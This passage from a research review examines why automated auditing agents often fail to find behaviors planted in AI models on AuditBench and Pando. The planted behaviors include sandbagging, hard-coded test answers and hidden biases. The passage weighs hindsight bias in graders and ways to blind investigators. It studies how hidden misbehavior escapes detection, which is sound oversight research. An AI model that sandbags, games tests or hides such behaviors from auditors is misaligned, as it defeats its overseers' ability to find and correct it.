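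Tools can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering a model toward honesty made it confess to flaws it didn't have, and agents followed these false leads. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, Petri summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

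Finally, the researchers suggest that recognizing evidence for a known behavior is easier than thinking of the behavior. For example, in a model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coding.

The researchers used Sonnet's judgments on 12 of the 56 models to choose settings for several tools. The final results include these 12, so they may slightly overstate how well the tools work. One of the two successes that the paper highlights involves one of these models, which the researchers had used to tune the sparse autoencoder tool. Features from that tool raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16 audits.

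### Hindsight as a further explanation

Hindsight could also contribute to the gap, although AuditBench does not propose this explanation. Evidence looks clearer to someone who knows what it points to, so Sonnet may have rated some outputs as strong evidence even though no blinded reader could have used them. The programming features may be an example. They seem revealing to a reader who knows that the model fakes programming solutions, but they might appear in any model that has seen a lot of code. Researchers who analyzed the UK sandbagging models after learning the answers faced the same problem.

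The gap could come from hindsight or from the difficulty of thinking of the right hypothesis. If that difficulty causes it, the evidence is good and a more imaginative investigator would succeed. But if hindsight causes it, the tool is worse than its score suggests, and a better investigator would not help much.

Sonnet had to imagine what an auditor without its knowledge would make of each output. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research showing that people are bad at this kind of task. They misjudge what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when they are paid to ignore it. Christian and Mazor then tested two AI models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, comparing each model's answers with and without the applicant's race and gender. For GPT-4.1,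 the two answers differed by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. The difference grew to 9.24 when the model was asked to estimate what it would have decided without the information.

Forecasting provides similar evidence. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions about events, some of which had happened before the models' training data ended. Telling the models to use only what was known before 2023 still left 52 percent of their advantage on these older questions. The advantage is unlikely to be due to the older questions being easier, because models also differed on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything they were supposed to ignore,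 so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

Neither experiment had a model judge how useful evidence would be to someone else. Sonnet also had instructions to reject generic outputs and signals that a busy auditor would miss, which may have limited the effect. Hindsight cannot explain every failure, because agents misread one model's rising enthusiasm even though Petri's summaries described it explicitly.

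An experiment could separate these explanations by taking the outputs that Sonnet called strong evidence and showing them to fresh copies of one model that differ only in what they know. The explanations predict different results:

| What the reader knows and does | Agents use good evidence badly | The right idea is hard to think of | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and names ten behaviors | Usually succeeds | Usually fails | Usually fails |
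| Sees a list of all 14 behaviors and picks one | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Right about 1 time in 14 |
| Believes that a different behavior was planted and rates the evidence | Seldom calls it strong | Seldom calls it strong | Often calls it strong |

The test with a list of 14 behaviors is the most useful, because investigators don't have to invent a hypothesis and still aren't told the answer. The wrong behavior in the last test should be clearly different from the right one, because evidence of flattery, for example, could reasonably count as evidence of excessive optimism.

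Results from a later tool show how much an informed reader can add. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviors it has learned. At least one description was correct for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, but an agent using the add-on succeeded in 59 percent of its audits, the best result with any tool they compared. The two figures measure different things. The first counts a model if any of its many descriptions is correct, and only someone who knows the answer can tell which one that is.

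Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to Cedar and Oak, the sandbaggers from the UK exercise. The resulting answers contained a claim of some form of sandbagging 33.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. A sandbagger's answer is therefore only about twice as likely to contain such a claim, so a single claim raises a 40 percent suspicion of sandbagging to 58 percent. Shenoy and colleagues do not report results for Baobab, Maple or Yew, which would have been a fairer comparison.

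### Separating a tool from simply asking

An investigator with a new tool may succeed because the tool reveals something about the network, or only because it elicits more output from the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to distinguish these two explanations. They trained 720 small models, based on Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, a model answers whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as the car's color and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

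Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and a third to cite fields unrelated to the rule. The rest had no training in explanation. Every investigator saw the same ten randomly chosen examples of a model's decisions and at most one extra source of information about those examples. GPT-5.1 used this material to write down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the other 90 cases.

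Fixing the examples limits what a tool can take credit for. If D is the set of examples, V the model's explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The gain here is the most the tool could add for an ideal investigator. I is the information that W provides about the decision beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the tool only repeats what the model would have output when asked, I and the gain are both zero.

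The table shows how often the investigators predicted the models' decisions correctly:

| Information beyond the ten examples | No training in explanation | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
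| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they told the truth and did slightly worse than no extra information when they misled. Relevance patching and simple gradients, which estimate how strongly each field affects the decision, helped in all three conditions. The other methods based on the network's internals added almost nothing, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy by about two points in two of the conditions. The 90 percent intervals are about two points either way, so the small differences between methods mean little.

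Relevance patching was better at finding the right fields than you would expect from its accuracy. In the models with no training in explanation, it raised the score for naming the correct fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The investigators often still got the exact cutoffs wrong, and with four-field rules even the best method predicted only 61 percent of decisions.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the internal methods failed, using 80 of the car models. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56 percent of the variation in the scores that relevance patching gave each field. It explained only 2 percent for the logit lens, which translates the network's intermediate activity into words. Another 47 percent of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading, whether or not it affected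 the decision.

That result suggests how hindsight could affect grading in AuditBench. A grader who knows that a rule depends on horsepower will notice "horsepower" in a tool's output and may call it strong evidence, even if "color" is just as prominent. An investigator who doesn't know the rule has no reason to choose one word over the other.

Pando is much simpler than a real audit. Its models are small, the important fields have names, and investigators cannot choose their own questions. A tool that fails on Pando could still help an investigator who can follow up on a clue, as some internal tools did in AuditBench.

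Knowing the form of the answer also helped. Zhong and colleagues built the fact that the rule was a decision tree into a program, which took a vote among possible trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored between 76.3 and 78.5 percent without using the network's internals, about as well as GPT-5.1 did with simple gradients. Part of its advantage may come from searching more systematically than a language model does.

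### What automated investigators inherit

Automated investigators are easier to blind than people because they can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones and are easy to rerun. Researchers can also repeat an audit with one sentence of the instructions changed to measure how the investigator's beliefs affect the result. For example, they could tell half of the agents that a flaw exists and the other half that there may be none, and give both groups some models with planted flaws and some ordinary models.

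AuditBench did not vary this belief. Its instructions told every agent that the model had a planted behavior, repeated this whenever the agent continued its work, and told it to keep searching even when it was certain of its answer. Model graders can change their verdicts in response to a sentence about consequences, so these repeated instructions could plausibly affect an investigator too.

The helper tools' instructions included a hint, absent from the agent's own, that the planted behavior was not toxic but related to general worries about AI safety. Some of the helpers' advantage could come from this hint rather than from the larger number of prompts. Giving the agent the same hint in every condition would show whether it does.

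Talaei and colleagues describe a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a hidden bias, or what that bias might be. But they gave Petri instructions written for finding biased preferences, because its usual scenarios are designed to find other kinds of misbehavior. Petri's success rate of 33 to 37 percent on their unmodified test models is therefore the rate for an auditor that was told what type of flaw to look for.

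As with the published UK models, a newer investigator may have learned the answers in training, so it could recognize the name PRISM-4 and recall the list of 14 behaviors. Li and colleagues' results suggest that telling it to ignore this knowledge would not be enough.

Starting a fresh copy of a model removes only what was in the earlier conversation, and whoever writes the new prompt can put it back. Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 consult a copy of itself that had not seen an applicant's race or gender. GPT-4.1 never stated either outright in its prompts to the copy, but when it was told to ignore race and gender, 33 percent of those prompts revealed the applicant's gender through a pronoun. A lead agent that assigns parts of an audit to other agents could pass on its suspicions in the same way, so a separate program should check its messages before the other agents read them.
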